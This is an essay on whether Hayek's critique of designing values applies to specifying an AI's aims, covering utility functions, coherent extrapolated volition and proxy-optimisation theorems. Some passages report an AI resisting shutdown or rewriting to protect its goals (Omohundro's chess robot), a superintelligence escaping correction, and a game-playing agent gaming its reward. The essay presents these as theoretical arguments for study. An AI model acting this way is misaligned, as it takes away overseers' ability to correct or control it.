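# Hayek's critique of constructivist rationalism applied to AI value specification and coherent extrapolated volition

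## Why anyone would settle an AI's aims in advance

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an economist and political philosopher who argued that nobody can design a society's values and institutions from scratch, because they embody more knowledge than any designer has. He used the term "constructivist rationalism" for the opposite belief, that people can redesign at will whatever people have made. Some AI researchers have set themselves a task that looks much like the one he thought hopeless. They hold that someone must correctly specify what a powerful AI system should aim at before it begins to act. Whether Hayek's argument applies to them depends on what they would settle in advance and why they think it cannot wait.

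### Targets and techniques

An AI system's alignment target is what it should aim at or take its guidance from, and the technique is whatever makes it do so. If a company wants a helpful and harmless chatbot, "helpful and harmless" is the target. The technique might be reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the company pays people to rank the chatbot's answers and then trains it towards the kind they ranked highly. Either can go wrong alone, since a flawless technique will instil even a terrible target. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes "Goalcraft" for choosing goals and "Aimability" for making a system pursue them, on the ground that people can work on one while knowing little of the other.

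That separation is probably too clean. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) calls it the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. His doubt comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Utilitarianism also tells an agent to maximise a quantity, whereas a right forbids certain acts however much total good they would produce. Gabriel suspects that designers may struggle to guarantee respect for rights in an agent built to optimise, so the choice of technique may narrow the choice of values.

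An alignment target also has to be spelled out. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes three stages: a rough idea, a detailed specification that outsiders can argue about, and an encoding that a training process can use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, skipped the second stage in its early work, when a large set of ratings by crowd workers determined what "helpful" and "harmless" meant in practice. It later wrote a list of principles, drawing some from the UN's declaration of human rights and some from Apple's terms of service. Writing such a list is one form of value specification, which means stating in advance, in code or in words, what a system should treat as good.

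Deciding what the specification should say is harder, and Gabriel considers six candidates. An AI that follows instructions literally can give its owner what he asked for instead of what he wanted, as happened to King Midas. Gabriel cites a program, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that follows intentions will act on misinformed or malicious ones too. One that infers preferences from behaviour will learn from addicts, and from people who want little because they have never had much. Correcting those preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning leaves harmful ends in place, and an AI that served a person's interests might steal for her. Gabriel ends with moral values, which raises the question of whose. He proposes looking for a fair process by which people choose principles, rather than for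 the one true moral theory.

### A target as a formula

The most exact form a target can take is a utility function: a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that a system can choose the action with the highest expected number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She can end up dry but lugging the umbrella, or wet, or dry with her hands free. Say these outcomes are worth 5, 0 and 10 to her, and the chance of rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if she does the act:

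EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella gives her a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

| | First set of utilities | Second set of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

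Both sets rank the outcomes in the same order, yet on the second she should leave the umbrella at home. Anyone who writes a utility function therefore has to get the relative distances between outcomes right as well as their order, though adding the same amount to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't affect the choice. This is easy enough with umbrellas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers the life of an ascetic monk and the life of a happy libertine, and allows that there may be no good answer to which contains more good. A utility function must still assign a number to each. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) discusses goods that are hard to compare in this way in a companion entry, as one of four standing challenges to expected utility.

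*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the tendencies that advanced AI systems would share, argues that such systems will come to have coherent utility functions because inconsistent preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standard. Omohundro expects a system that can inspect and rewrite itself to remove such faults until it behaves as an ideal maximiser of expected utility. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more sceptical of a related argument, that an agent with incoherent probabilities will lose money to a clever bookmaker. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by staying incoherent. The same reply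 seems to apply to Omohundro's example, so it is far from certain that all capable systems will end up with coherent utility functions.

### Why the aims might have to come first

The argument for getting an AI's goal right the first time requires only that the system have some final goal and be able to foresee the effects of its actions. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. Suppose its owners propose to rewrite it so that it plays checkers instead. The robot expects to win a thousand more games of chess if they leave it alone and none if they rewrite it. The rewritten robot would rate a future full of checkers very highly, but the present robot makes the choice, and it judges futures only by chess wins. It therefore has a reason to stop the rewrite, and the same reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

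Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. He confines the point to final goals, since any intelligent agent will drop and adopt subgoals as it learns. Both men list exceptions. An agent might take on a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would set back its other goals, and let others see it to deter them. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up storage and will almost never matter. Or it might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Bostrom notes that people often let their values drift happily, and that someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it in a way she doesn't yet. Both men argue from the structure of goal-directed choice and report no experiments, and how much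 this reason would influence a real system depends on how closely the system resembles the agent in the argument.

A protected goal would matter less if people could undo its effects. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, points out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can act faster than people can understand what the machines are doing, so people may learn too late that they should have turned one off. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he finds out that he should have stopped six months earlier. Bostrom argues that if the first superintelligence were an agent with open-ended goals, it might gain a decisive advantage and shape the whole future to its preferences, leaving nobody able to correct its goals.

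Together, the two halves of the argument suggest that designers may be unable to change the first target they give an AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of such systems, built much of its early work on this worry. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares writes that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the formal specification might fit human intentions poorly. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists three problems to solve: how to make an agent pursue the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers as they improve its design. If somebody solved the last problem, designers could start with a poor target and correct it as they went. People who think engineers can build machines that accept correction therefore have less reason to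 settle an AI's aims in advance.

Current practice does not look much like the feared case. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), most techniques train systems to comply with policies that companies write or to satisfy the preferences that individual users reveal, and companies revise their policies. OpenAI, for instance, changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, in response to pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Juggins concedes that the original idea of alignment assumed cleanly defined goals, which language models do not have; for them the word means something closer to steering a set of behavioural tendencies. "In advance" then means before the next round of training. But he also describes how a laboratory could choose a new target for each model until one is capable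 enough that the old process can no longer change it, making that model's target permanent without anyone having decided that it should be.

Others reject the whole framing. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that no technical design can settle alignment, because developers, users, regulators and bystanders want different things and know different things about the system. He wants institutions to manage these differences over time and give the people affected ways to contest how the objectives are set. This is good advice as long as people can still contest the objectives, but Omohundro and Bostrom expect them to lose that ability.

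### Four kinds of target

Designers who accept the argument, even in its weaker form, still have to choose how much to write down. The most direct option is a formula, called a utility function. The next is a list of values in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A less direct option is a procedure that the AI computes. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would agree it wanted if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. The least direct option is a procedure that people carry out, such as public deliberation or lawmaking, whose results the AI then follows.

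An indirect target specifies how to find the answer instead of giving it. It is process-based if actual people, rather than the AI's model of them, produce the answers over time. Indirect targets appeal to anyone persuaded by Bostrom, because an AI whose final goal is to do what certain people would want can protect that goal as strongly as the chess robot protects its own, and still change nearly everything it does as it learns more about them, since only its subgoals have to change.

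Juggins sorts targets by who can change them and when. People set a static target once. With a semi-static target, the category in which he places CEV, people write the updating procedure once and the AI follows it from then on. With a fully dynamic target, people stay in control throughout, though with a superhuman AI they would need its help even to understand what they were controlling. He admits that the boundaries blur, since CEV can also be seen as a set of instructions that people write once and then let run.

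### Hayek and the planners

Hayek, a Vienna-born economist who won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 1974, mainly opposed central planners, who wanted an authority to decide what a society should produce and at what prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* traces his reply to a 1945 essay. He conceded that if one mind had all the information about what people prefer and what means exist, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of pure logic. But the data are never "given" to a single mind. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and they use less of it. The result is what Hayek meant by a spontaneous order, a pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone having designed it.

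According to the encyclopedia's entry, even a very powerful computer, which a superintelligent AI would be, could not remove the difficulty, because the planner lacks access to the information and more processing does not supply it. The entry also argues, in what it presents as a charitable reconstruction of Hayek, that some of the information does not exist until people trade, because there is no fact about the right price of a thing apart from what buyers and sellers do. Hayek thought that language and morals had also developed without design, though people had once credited both to some genius of the past.

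Hayek's argument about morals is relevant to alignment researchers because they propose to write morals down. But while a planner could take Hayek's advice and leave the market alone, the builders of a capable AI have no equivalent option, because a system that pursues goals will have some goal. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, and that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. A goal that nobody chose would not be a spontaneous order in Hayek's sense, and would lack the knowledge he thought inherited morals contain.

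Hayek's case against planning a society may or may not apply to planning an AI's values. If it does, designers may not be able to answer it by declining to plan, but they can plan less by specifying only the procedure that finds the values. Either this escapes Hayek's objection that no one can write a complete system of values in advance, or it moves the same act of design to the choice of procedure.

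## What Hayek meant by constructivist rationalism

In *The Errors of Constructivism* (1978), Hayek recalls an "innocent sounding formula" that had impressed him almost fifty years earlier, which held that because people made their own institutions, they must be able to change them whenever they like to get what they want. The formula sounds harmless because people did make the English language and the law of contract. But they made them without deciding to, so they may not be able to change them deliberately.

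In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) defines constructivist rationalism as the assumption that all social institutions "are, and ought to be, the product of deliberate design". He thinks both claims are false. Many institutions arose without anyone designing them, and a society that relied wholly on design would have to give up much of the knowledge its members now use.

Hayek gave a fuller description in *Kinds of Rationalism* (1965), a lecture delivered in Tokyo in 1964. The constructivist believes that people invented every useful institution knowing the good it would do, and that they should invent future ones the same way. He approves of an institution only to the extent that someone can show its particular effects are better than those of an alternative. He believes that people can choose the result they like best out of all possible results and shape their institutions to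 produce it. He never relies on an automatic process when conscious thought would lead him to prefer a different outcome. Anyone who writes a utility function for a powerful AI comes close to sharing the belief that people can choose the best result and produce it, though she may share none of the others.

Hayek blamed the French philosopher René Descartes for constructivist rationalism, though he admitted that Descartes himself had not applied it to morals or society. Descartes resolved to accept nothing as true unless he could derive it from premises that were clear and beyond doubt. His followers applied the same test to conduct, and rules that nobody could derive this way began to look like superstition. Medieval writers had used "reason" to mean a capacity to recognise truth, especially moral truth, but the word came to mean a capacity to deduce. Hayek cited Voltaire's advice that anyone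 who wants good laws should burn the ones he has and make new ones. He also cited the economist John Maynard Keynes, who recalled in 1938 that he and his friends had claimed the right to judge every case on its merits and had recognised no duty to obey general rules.

Hayek's main objection is that nobody has the knowledge that the doctrine requires. An engineer needs all the relevant data and full control over his materials, but the success of people's actions in society depends on more particular facts than anyone can know. Hayek used the term "synoptic delusion" for arguing as though a single mind knew all these facts. He did not expect science to solve this problem. Scientists can use theories to work out what would happen under certain conditions, but to predict a particular event, somebody must also find out whether those conditions hold. The theory of evolution explains in principle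 how every species arose, yet no biologist can learn enough about the past to derive a given animal from the theory, or enough about the future to predict the next species.

Hayek also objected to the doctrine's view of the mind, in which reason existed fully formed before morals, law and language and so could design them. He thought that reason and these institutions had developed together, each changing the other. Children learn to speak by following rules they could not state, and with the language they learn ways of classifying and judging the world. In his account, the mind consists of such rules more than it makes them. A person who tries to redesign her society's values from scratch therefore has to rely on ways of thinking that came from those values. For a related reason, he distrusted phrases in which society "wills" or "values" something, because they suggest a single mind where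 none exists.

Hayek sometimes seems to move from the claim that nobody designed an institution to the suggestion that nobody could. The history alone can't support that step, so the argument has to rest on his objections about knowledge and the mind. Languages usually develop without a designer, but Ludwik Zamenhof designed Esperanto, which he published in 1887 and people still speak. Hayek would probably have pointed out that Zamenhof took most of its vocabulary from existing European languages.

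It is also somewhat unclear who Hayek's opponents are. The political theorist Nick Cowen (in *Hayek*) names Bertrand Russell, H. G. Wells, Saint-Simon and Comte as representatives of constructivism, and thinks it has few explicit supporters left, even among socialists. But a person can attempt what constructivism recommends without believing it. For example, a programmer who has to give an AI a complete ranking of outcomes doesn't need an opinion about where morals came from.

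### Made and grown orders

Hayek thought a society could be orderly without anyone having arranged it. An order, in his sense, is a state of affairs in which someone who knows one part can form expectations about the rest that have a good chance of being correct. For instance, a stranger in town can expect the baker to take money for bread. Hayek calls an order that a person or group has arranged, such as an army or a company, a made order, or taxis, from a Greek word for arrangement. A grown or spontaneous order, which he also calls a cosmos, forms when many people follow certain rules while going about their own business.

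Hayek blamed the ancient Greeks for making such orders hard to see. They divided everything into the natural and the artificial, but a language belongs in both groups because people produced it without planning it. Hayek often used a better description from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, "the result of human action but not of human design".

A made order has the purpose its maker gives it, and can be only as complex as its maker can keep track of. A grown order can become far more complex. It has no purpose of its own, although it helps people pursue theirs. The drawback is that nobody controls its details. Cowen compares it to a lawn, where a gardener can prepare the ground but can't decide where each blade will stand or build a blade to a specification. Hayek held that people can improve a grown order only by improving the general rules its members follow. They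 have to go slowly, because they only partly understand what depends on each rule.

A made order depends on shared ends. The staff of a company work towards targets that its managers set. The members of a small band of hunters can act together because they know much the same facts and want much the same things. Millions of strangers don't share facts and aims in this way, but Hayek argued that common rules of conduct allow them to cooperate. The rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against theft and fraud, and they apply equally to people who want different things. Many people follow a rule without being able to put it into words or knowing what good it does.

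Hayek contrasted two versions of utilitarianism to explain what difference rules make. In his reading, David Hume thought that people do better when everyone follows the same abstract rules, even in cases where this does visible harm, because no mind can trace all the consequences of an act through a complex society. Jeremy Bentham and his school wanted to judge each act by the pleasure and pain it would cause. Hayek accepted Hume's version, at least in the Tokyo lecture, and treated Bentham's as a clear case of constructivism. An agent that maximises expected utility resembles Bentham in judging each act by its consequences.

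Hayek held that a free society has no common hierarchy of ends. A utility function is about as complete a hierarchy of ends as anyone could write. A society run by an AI that maximised a utility function would be what Hayek called a made order, and the AI's ends would replace those of the society's members.

### Criticism from inside

People can still reject rules they inherit. Hayek's method of reform is immanent criticism, which judges one rule by how well it fits the other rules people continue to accept. For example, someone who objects to "between you and I" can point out that English speakers say "between us" and never "between we". She is using some English usages to criticise another. She couldn't question all of them at once, because she needs some of them to state her objection.

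Judges work in much the same way in the common law, the body of English law that courts built up by deciding particular cases. Suppose an old rule gives a landowner all the space above his land, and a farmer sues an airline for flying over his field. The judge can question the rule, but she does so by considering what other rules protect, such as the farmer's quiet use of his land and the public's freedom to travel. She might decide that he owns only as much of the air as he can use. The next judge may take her decision as settled and question a different rule.

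Hayek set out the method in a passage that the economist Arthur Diamond quotes at length in *F. A. Hayek on Constructivism and Ethics* (1980). People test a rule against another rule that nobody is questioning for the present purpose. The final test is whether the rules together let different people's actions fit with one another, which matters more than whether the rules are logically consistent. A critic can examine any part of a tradition this way but never all of it, so people "can always only tinker with parts of a given whole". In the Tokyo lecture, Hayek says that when values conflict, people can use reason to find out which of their values are at odds and which matter only as a means to others, but must then take the remaining values as given.

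Diamond calls this relativism, and says most people want to say that Idi Amin's massacres in Uganda were wrong absolutely, not just by the standards of Western culture. Hayek could partly answer this, because a critic inside Uganda could presumably have appealed to Ugandan rules against murder. But his method has trouble rejecting a cruel rule that fits well with everything around it. A stable caste system might pass the final test, since everyone in it knows what to expect of everyone else. This serious weakness helps explain why some people would rather work out values from a better starting point than the one they inherited.

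### Prices, tradition and reason

Hayek's critique of constructivism grew out of his argument about prices. He told his Tokyo audience that it all started with a 1937 essay on economics and knowledge, and that he reached the rest only by going back to the old idea of freedom under law. But the critique also covers morals, law and language, which have no prices. It includes the claim that reason is partly a product of the institutions that constructivists would use it to redesign. Showing that a computer could allocate steel as well as a market does would weaken the argument about prices but not that claim.

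In both arguments, Hayek insisted that he was disputing facts. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he even concedes that if central direction could produce as much as the market does, doing so justly would pose a grave moral problem. He thought it couldn't, because socialists were mistaken about how people generate and use knowledge. An AI researcher who rejects his politics therefore still has to address his claims about what anyone can know.

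Hayek still favored some deliberate reform. He wrote *Law, Legislation and Liberty* because he thought that the constitutions of Western democracies had failed to limit government, and its introduction states that "new institutional invention is needed". The third volume contains a model constitution, despite his criticism of design. He also wanted to end the government's monopoly of money, and he thought that legislators sometimes need to correct grown law. He defended old rules because they may carry knowledge, rather than because they are old, as a conservative might. This leaves open the possibility that a particular rule carries none.

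Hayek sometimes called himself an anti-rationalist but came to regard the label as misleading. If rationalism means wanting to make reason as effective as possible, he wrote, "I am myself a rationalist". He preferred to call his position "critical rationalism", a term he took from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the Tokyo lecture he compared reason to a dangerous explosive that is very useful when handled with care but can otherwise blow up a civilisation. Cowen also reads him as opposing the abuse of reason, not its use. Hayek also feared that those who expect too much of reason end up turning against it. They assume that all reasonable people will agree on common ends, find that they don't, and then impose ends that nobody has justified.

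### Does the category hold together?

*Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs*, an essay from the American conservative educational organisation ISI, lists four traits of the constructivist outlook: a belief that reason is independent of society and can design a civilisation, a radical rejection of tradition, a tendency to think of society as though it were a person, and a demand that people justify their values rationally. Hayek also claimed that all modern socialism, planning and totalitarianism derived from this kind of rationalism.

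Diamond doubts that the views Hayek calls constructivist go together. He finds Hayek using the term on three levels. In the theory of knowledge, the constructivist has great confidence in reason, or relies on deduction from obvious premises. In ethics he believes in a social contract or follows Bentham, and in politics he is a central planner. Hayek never explains how a view on one level leads to a view on another, beyond saying that certain steps are "almost inevitable". To test the connection, Diamond listed the people Hayek had classified in his writings, and found 21 constructivists, 15 critical rationalists and five people in between.

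Several of the most important thinkers fit badly into Hayek's division between constructivist and critical rationalists. Hegel and Marx appear among the constructivists, yet both thought that human institutions develop through history without anyone designing the whole. Popper is Hayek's model of a critical rationalist, but he was optimistic about human reason and associated distrust of it with authoritarian politics, while Hayek associated that distrust with liberalism. John Locke based government on a social contract, which ought to make him a constructivist, but he was also a founder of the liberal tradition Hayek wanted to defend, and Hayek never quite put him on either side.

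Diamond concludes that Hayek's categories are of little use, and they probably are as a way of sorting thinkers. The objection does much less damage to Hayek's separate claims. Whether anyone can gather together everything that people value, for example, does not depend on whether Marx was a constructivist. But the objection does mean that calling an alignment proposal constructivist is not enough to show that it will fail, because a person may be confident about reason and wary of planning, or the other way round. Each of Hayek's claims needs its own defence and has to apply directly to the proposal.

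Diamond also finds an unexplained inconsistency in Hayek, who used a test of the kind he condemned. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek suggests that the best society is the one people would choose if they knew that chance alone would decide their starting position in it. This is close to John Rawls's theory of justice, which Rawls described as a more general version of the social contract. The inconsistency matters for AI because coherent extrapolated volition also appeals to what people would choose under conditions they are not in.

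### *The Fatal Conceit* and its editor

Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit*, is named after the belief he opposed, that people can use reason to shape the social world as they wish. According to the book, modern civilisation arose because people adopted certain moral practices that they usually did not understand and could not prove valid. The book is shorter and more polemical than *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, and scholars have disputed how much of it Hayek wrote.

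The book started in 1978 as a plan for a grand debate, probably in Paris, at which leading socialists would face defenders of the market over the question "Was Socialism a Mistake?" When that proved impractical, Hayek's colleagues encouraged him to write a short manifesto. It grew into a large work in three parts, which was then cut down to the short book. W. W. Bartley, the founding editor of Hayek's collected works, gives this account in his foreword but doesn't say who did the shortening. In his preface, Hayek thanks Bartley, who "took this volume in hand" when Hayek fell ill just before completing the final draft, and then prepared it for the publishers.

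That phrase could cover anything from correcting punctuation to rewriting whole chapters. Bartley described *The Fatal Conceit* as "fresh from Hayek's hand", but he is hardly a neutral witness. It is sensible to rely on the book only where Hayek makes the same point in a text whose authorship is undisputed. Little is lost by doing so, since he had already argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* and the Tokyo lecture that knowledge is limited, that reason has social origins and that inherited rules deserve respect.

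### The charge in four premises

The argument below, called "Hayek's charge" here, has four premises and a conclusion. It is a reconstruction that restates Hayek's claims about societies as claims about values. He did not write about what an AI should aim at, and none of these texts contains the argument in this form.

1. The collection premise: what people value is scattered among them and partly unspoken, so no one can gather it whole.
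2. The foresight premise: some of what people will value arises only as they live, argue and exchange, so no one can state it beforehand.
3. The standpoint premise: the reason that would redesign values grew out of them, so it cannot judge them all at once from outside.
4. The deference premise: rules that have survived carry knowledge their followers cannot state, so no one should replace them wholesale.

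Conclusion: no one can write a complete system of values in advance.

The collection premise goes furthest beyond what Hayek wrote. He says mainly that facts are scattered, such as what is scarce and where. Extending this to values is natural, because he also thinks that people live by many rules they can't put into words, but a critic could accept that facts are scattered and deny that values are scattered in the same way. The foresight premise develops his point that people cannot order their lives by a detailed plan because they must keep adapting to facts they did not know before. The standpoint premise comes from both his account of the mind and his method of immanent criticism. The deference premise comes from his claim that inherited rules embody many more trials and errors than one person could go through, which depends on a theory that groups with better rules displaced the others.

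The collection premise implies that nobody can write down everything people value now, and the foresight premise implies that nobody can write down everything they will come to value. Either premise alone would establish the conclusion, at least if a complete system has to cover both present and future values. The standpoint premise allows that somebody might write a complete system and denies only that she could check it from a position outside all values. The deference premise concerns what people ought to do, and someone could accept it while believing that a sufficiently reckless designer might succeed in writing the whole system down. An opponent therefore has to defeat both the collection premise and the foresight premise to escape the conclusion, and would then still have to show that the written system was worth adopting. The charge applies only to complete systems, so it does not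 affect a designer who writes a partial list and expects to revise it.

In *What do we want AI to align to?* (2025), a short essay on a personal website, sakimarquis applies part of this argument to AI. The writer compares a fixed, unified alignment target to central economic planning and expects it to fail in the same way, citing Hayek's point that nobody can collect all the knowledge dispersed among individuals. Everyday chatbot use provides the example. A person who wants a translation needs an obedient model, while a person who wants an argument tested needs one that pushes back. Most requests fall somewhere in between, at a point that is very hard to describe in a prompt. Sakimarquis also borrows Popper's idea that people cannot know today what they will learn later. A model aligned with the values of a few hundred years ago would now seem bizarre, and the writer expects the same to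 happen to any model permanently aligned with present values.

These are the collection and foresight premises, and the essay offers much less on the other two. sakimarquis asserts the comparison with planning more than argues for it, and recommends an alignment process that keeps evolving and always involves people. But sakimarquis explicitly sets aside scenarios in which an AI dominates humanity, which are a large part of why Bostrom and others thought the aims had to be settled first. If they are right that a capable system would protect whatever goals it started with, the comparison gives designers a good reason to distrust a fixed target but no way to keep the target open to change.

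## Utility functions and lists of values written by designers

A designer who writes a utility function for a powerful AI attempts what Hayek argued no one can do. Because the function covers every outcome, the designer has to settle every question of value those outcomes might raise, including questions nobody has asked yet. Writing a list of values is easier, but a designer who means the list to be final also claims that nothing important is missing from it. Alignment researchers came to distrust such lists too, mostly by thinking about minds rather than societies.

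### Ten commandments and 245 drives

Yudkowsky made the best-known attack on lists of values written by designers in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He mocked proposals to give an AI "Ten Commandments" or "Four Great Moral Principles", and complained that their inventors never asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong principles.

People understand moral instructions because they share a psychology. A child told to be kind already knows how it feels to be hurt or left out, so her parents don't have to explain it. Yudkowsky thought programmers forgot this when they pictured an AI as an attentive human student who would take their instructions as they meant them. In his example, an AI whose trainers wanted it to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

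Yudkowsky then argued that the commandments would be a bad idea even if the AI understood them. He represented what a person cares about as a function U(x), the sum of components U1(x), U2(x) and so on, one for each drive in human psychology. He thought there were hundreds of drives, and used 245 as an illustrative number. A designer who copies ten of them will copy them imperfectly, so the AI will pursue rough versions, V1(x) to V10(x). People will object wherever V1 differs from U1. They will object much more when the AI ignores U11 to U245, for instance by keeping them safe at the cost of their liberty. He added that people don't run on utility functions, so the choice of a formula already introduces some error. Most of the proposals he had seen copied only moral statements that sounded good to the people proposing them, rather than drives.

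Yudkowsky repeated the point in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 blog post. He wrote that good designers would not build an AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas", such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. His alternative was coherent extrapolated volition.

Researchers now call this problem the complexity of value. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates it with shopping. A buyer may care about a product's price, safety, beauty, reliability and bulk, how sustainably the maker produced it, and whether she wants to support the shop. Even if she considered only 24 criteria, she could not put a number on a product's elegance, or say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. The scores might not add up in any simple way either. Heylighen also thinks that people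 rely on most of their values without being aware of them, and so could not describe those values to a programmer.

Heylighen also claims that a complete utility function is impossible, because interacting variables can combine in more ways than any physical computer could process. But a complete function can be written in one line, since "the number of paperclips in the universe" gives a number to every outcome. His examples are evidence against a function that is complete and also matches what people care about, which is the kind designers want.

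### Too complex or too dispersed

Yudkowsky and Hayek reject the same lists for different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology is too complex to write down, partly because people share much of it without noticing. A designer who agreed with him would have one very complicated thing to copy, and might hope to learn much of it by studying a few people closely. Hayek's objection is that knowledge is dispersed among people who know different things. A designer who accepted this would have millions of things to copy, some of which do not exist until people deal with one another.

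Hayek and Yudkowsky would therefore disagree about whether better technology could help. Yudkowsky imagines that an AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain, which would go a long way towards solving his problem. Hayek would reply that no reading of separate brains contains what their owners will come to value after they have traded and argued. Yudkowsky still accepts much of the foresight premise, because he thought people today might look like barbarians to their descendants, but he had none of Hayek's respect for inherited rules as stores of knowledge.

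Even if Hayek is wrong that values are scattered among many people, they may be too complex for a designer to write down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a single designer who has definite preferences over outcomes but cannot state them exactly. If she sends the AI a message k bits long, the objective it builds from that message can contain at most k bits of information about what she values. A million choices between two options, for example, convey at most a million bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective would need far more information than any designer could practically supply.

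### What an omission costs

An incomplete list may still be good enough, depending on how values combine. Suppose a city lets an AI divide a budget of 100 among health, schools, parks and courts. The designer lists the first three and forgets the courts.

If the true value of a budget is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, each extra unit spent on something is worth less than the one before. The best budget then gives 25 to each, for a value of 4 × √25 = 20. The AI spends nothing on courts and 33.3 on each of the others, for a value of 3 × √33.3, or about 17.3. The city loses 13 per cent of the value it could have had, which is bad but not disastrous.

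If the true value is instead the product of the fourth roots of the four amounts, the best budget is the same and its value is 25. The AI also spends the money as before, but the value of its budget is 0 because it spends nothing on courts. This formula would be right if health, schools and parks were worthless in a city without courts. At the other extreme, if the value were the total amount spent, leaving out courts would do no harm. The harm therefore depends on whether more of one valued thing can make up for less of another.

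The result also depends on how much the designer leaves out. If value is the sum of the square roots of the money spent on each good, the best achievable value grows with the square root of the number of goods that get money. A designer who copied 10 of Yudkowsky's 245 drives, all equally important, would get √(10/245) of the possible value, or about a fifth. If value is the product of the amounts spent, she would get nothing. Human values probably include both kinds of case. Most people would give up some leisure for money, but few would give up all their friends for it.

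Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about omitted attributes. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, each with a lowest possible value. Her utility U is continuous and rises with each attribute. They represent limited resources by a cost function C, which also rises with each attribute and must not exceed zero. The AI receives a function of fewer than L attributes, which rises with each attribute it includes, and optimises it until it can do no better.

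If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the courts still had some money when the AI finished. It could have scored higher by moving a little of that money to the parks, so it had not finished.

That alone does not show that people end up badly off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a theorem about harm. Pick any level of utility u, however low. If the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimisation eventually takes the person's utility below u. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every u, the set of states

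{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without either running out of resources or making things worse than u. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. In their illustration, a platform that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community, but gives its algorithm only two of the four. Whichever two it picks, the optimisation ends in a loss.

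The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out two limits to this theorem. The theorem predicts harm only where an omitted attribute can fall far enough, which is not always possible. It also excludes every utility function that has a minimum, although things can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad they can get. The city budget shows both points. Neither spending on courts nor the value of the budget can fall below zero, so the theorem about unlimited harm does not apply, but the result that omitted goods end at their lowest level still does.

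Neth offers weaker conditions. If every best possible state includes more than the minimum of some omitted feature, an AI that optimises the incomplete objective will never reach a best state. A stronger condition, which he calls Actual Balance, requires some omitted feature to be above its minimum now, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum to be worse than the present one. If this holds, the AI will eventually leave people worse off than if they had never switched it on.

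Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. Suppose the city had been spending 85 on parks and 5 on each of the other three. With square roots, that budget is worth about 15.9, so the AI's budget, at 17.3, is better even without courts. With the product, any budget that gives something to all four is better than the AI's. Neth connects the condition to Chesterton's fence, the story of a reformer who wants to remove a fence without knowing why someone put it there. The condition is close to Hayek's deference premise but weaker. The existing arrangement does not need to contain any wisdom, as long as it now provides something that the designer left out and the AI could not make up for.

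### Why a strong optimiser makes it worse

The table starts from the best budget and shows what happens as the AI moves money out of the courts and divides it equally among the other three. Most of the city's loss comes at the end of this shift.

| Spent on courts | Spent on each of the others | Sum of square roots | Product of fourth roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 19.96 | 24.8 |
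| 5 | 31.7 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 0 |

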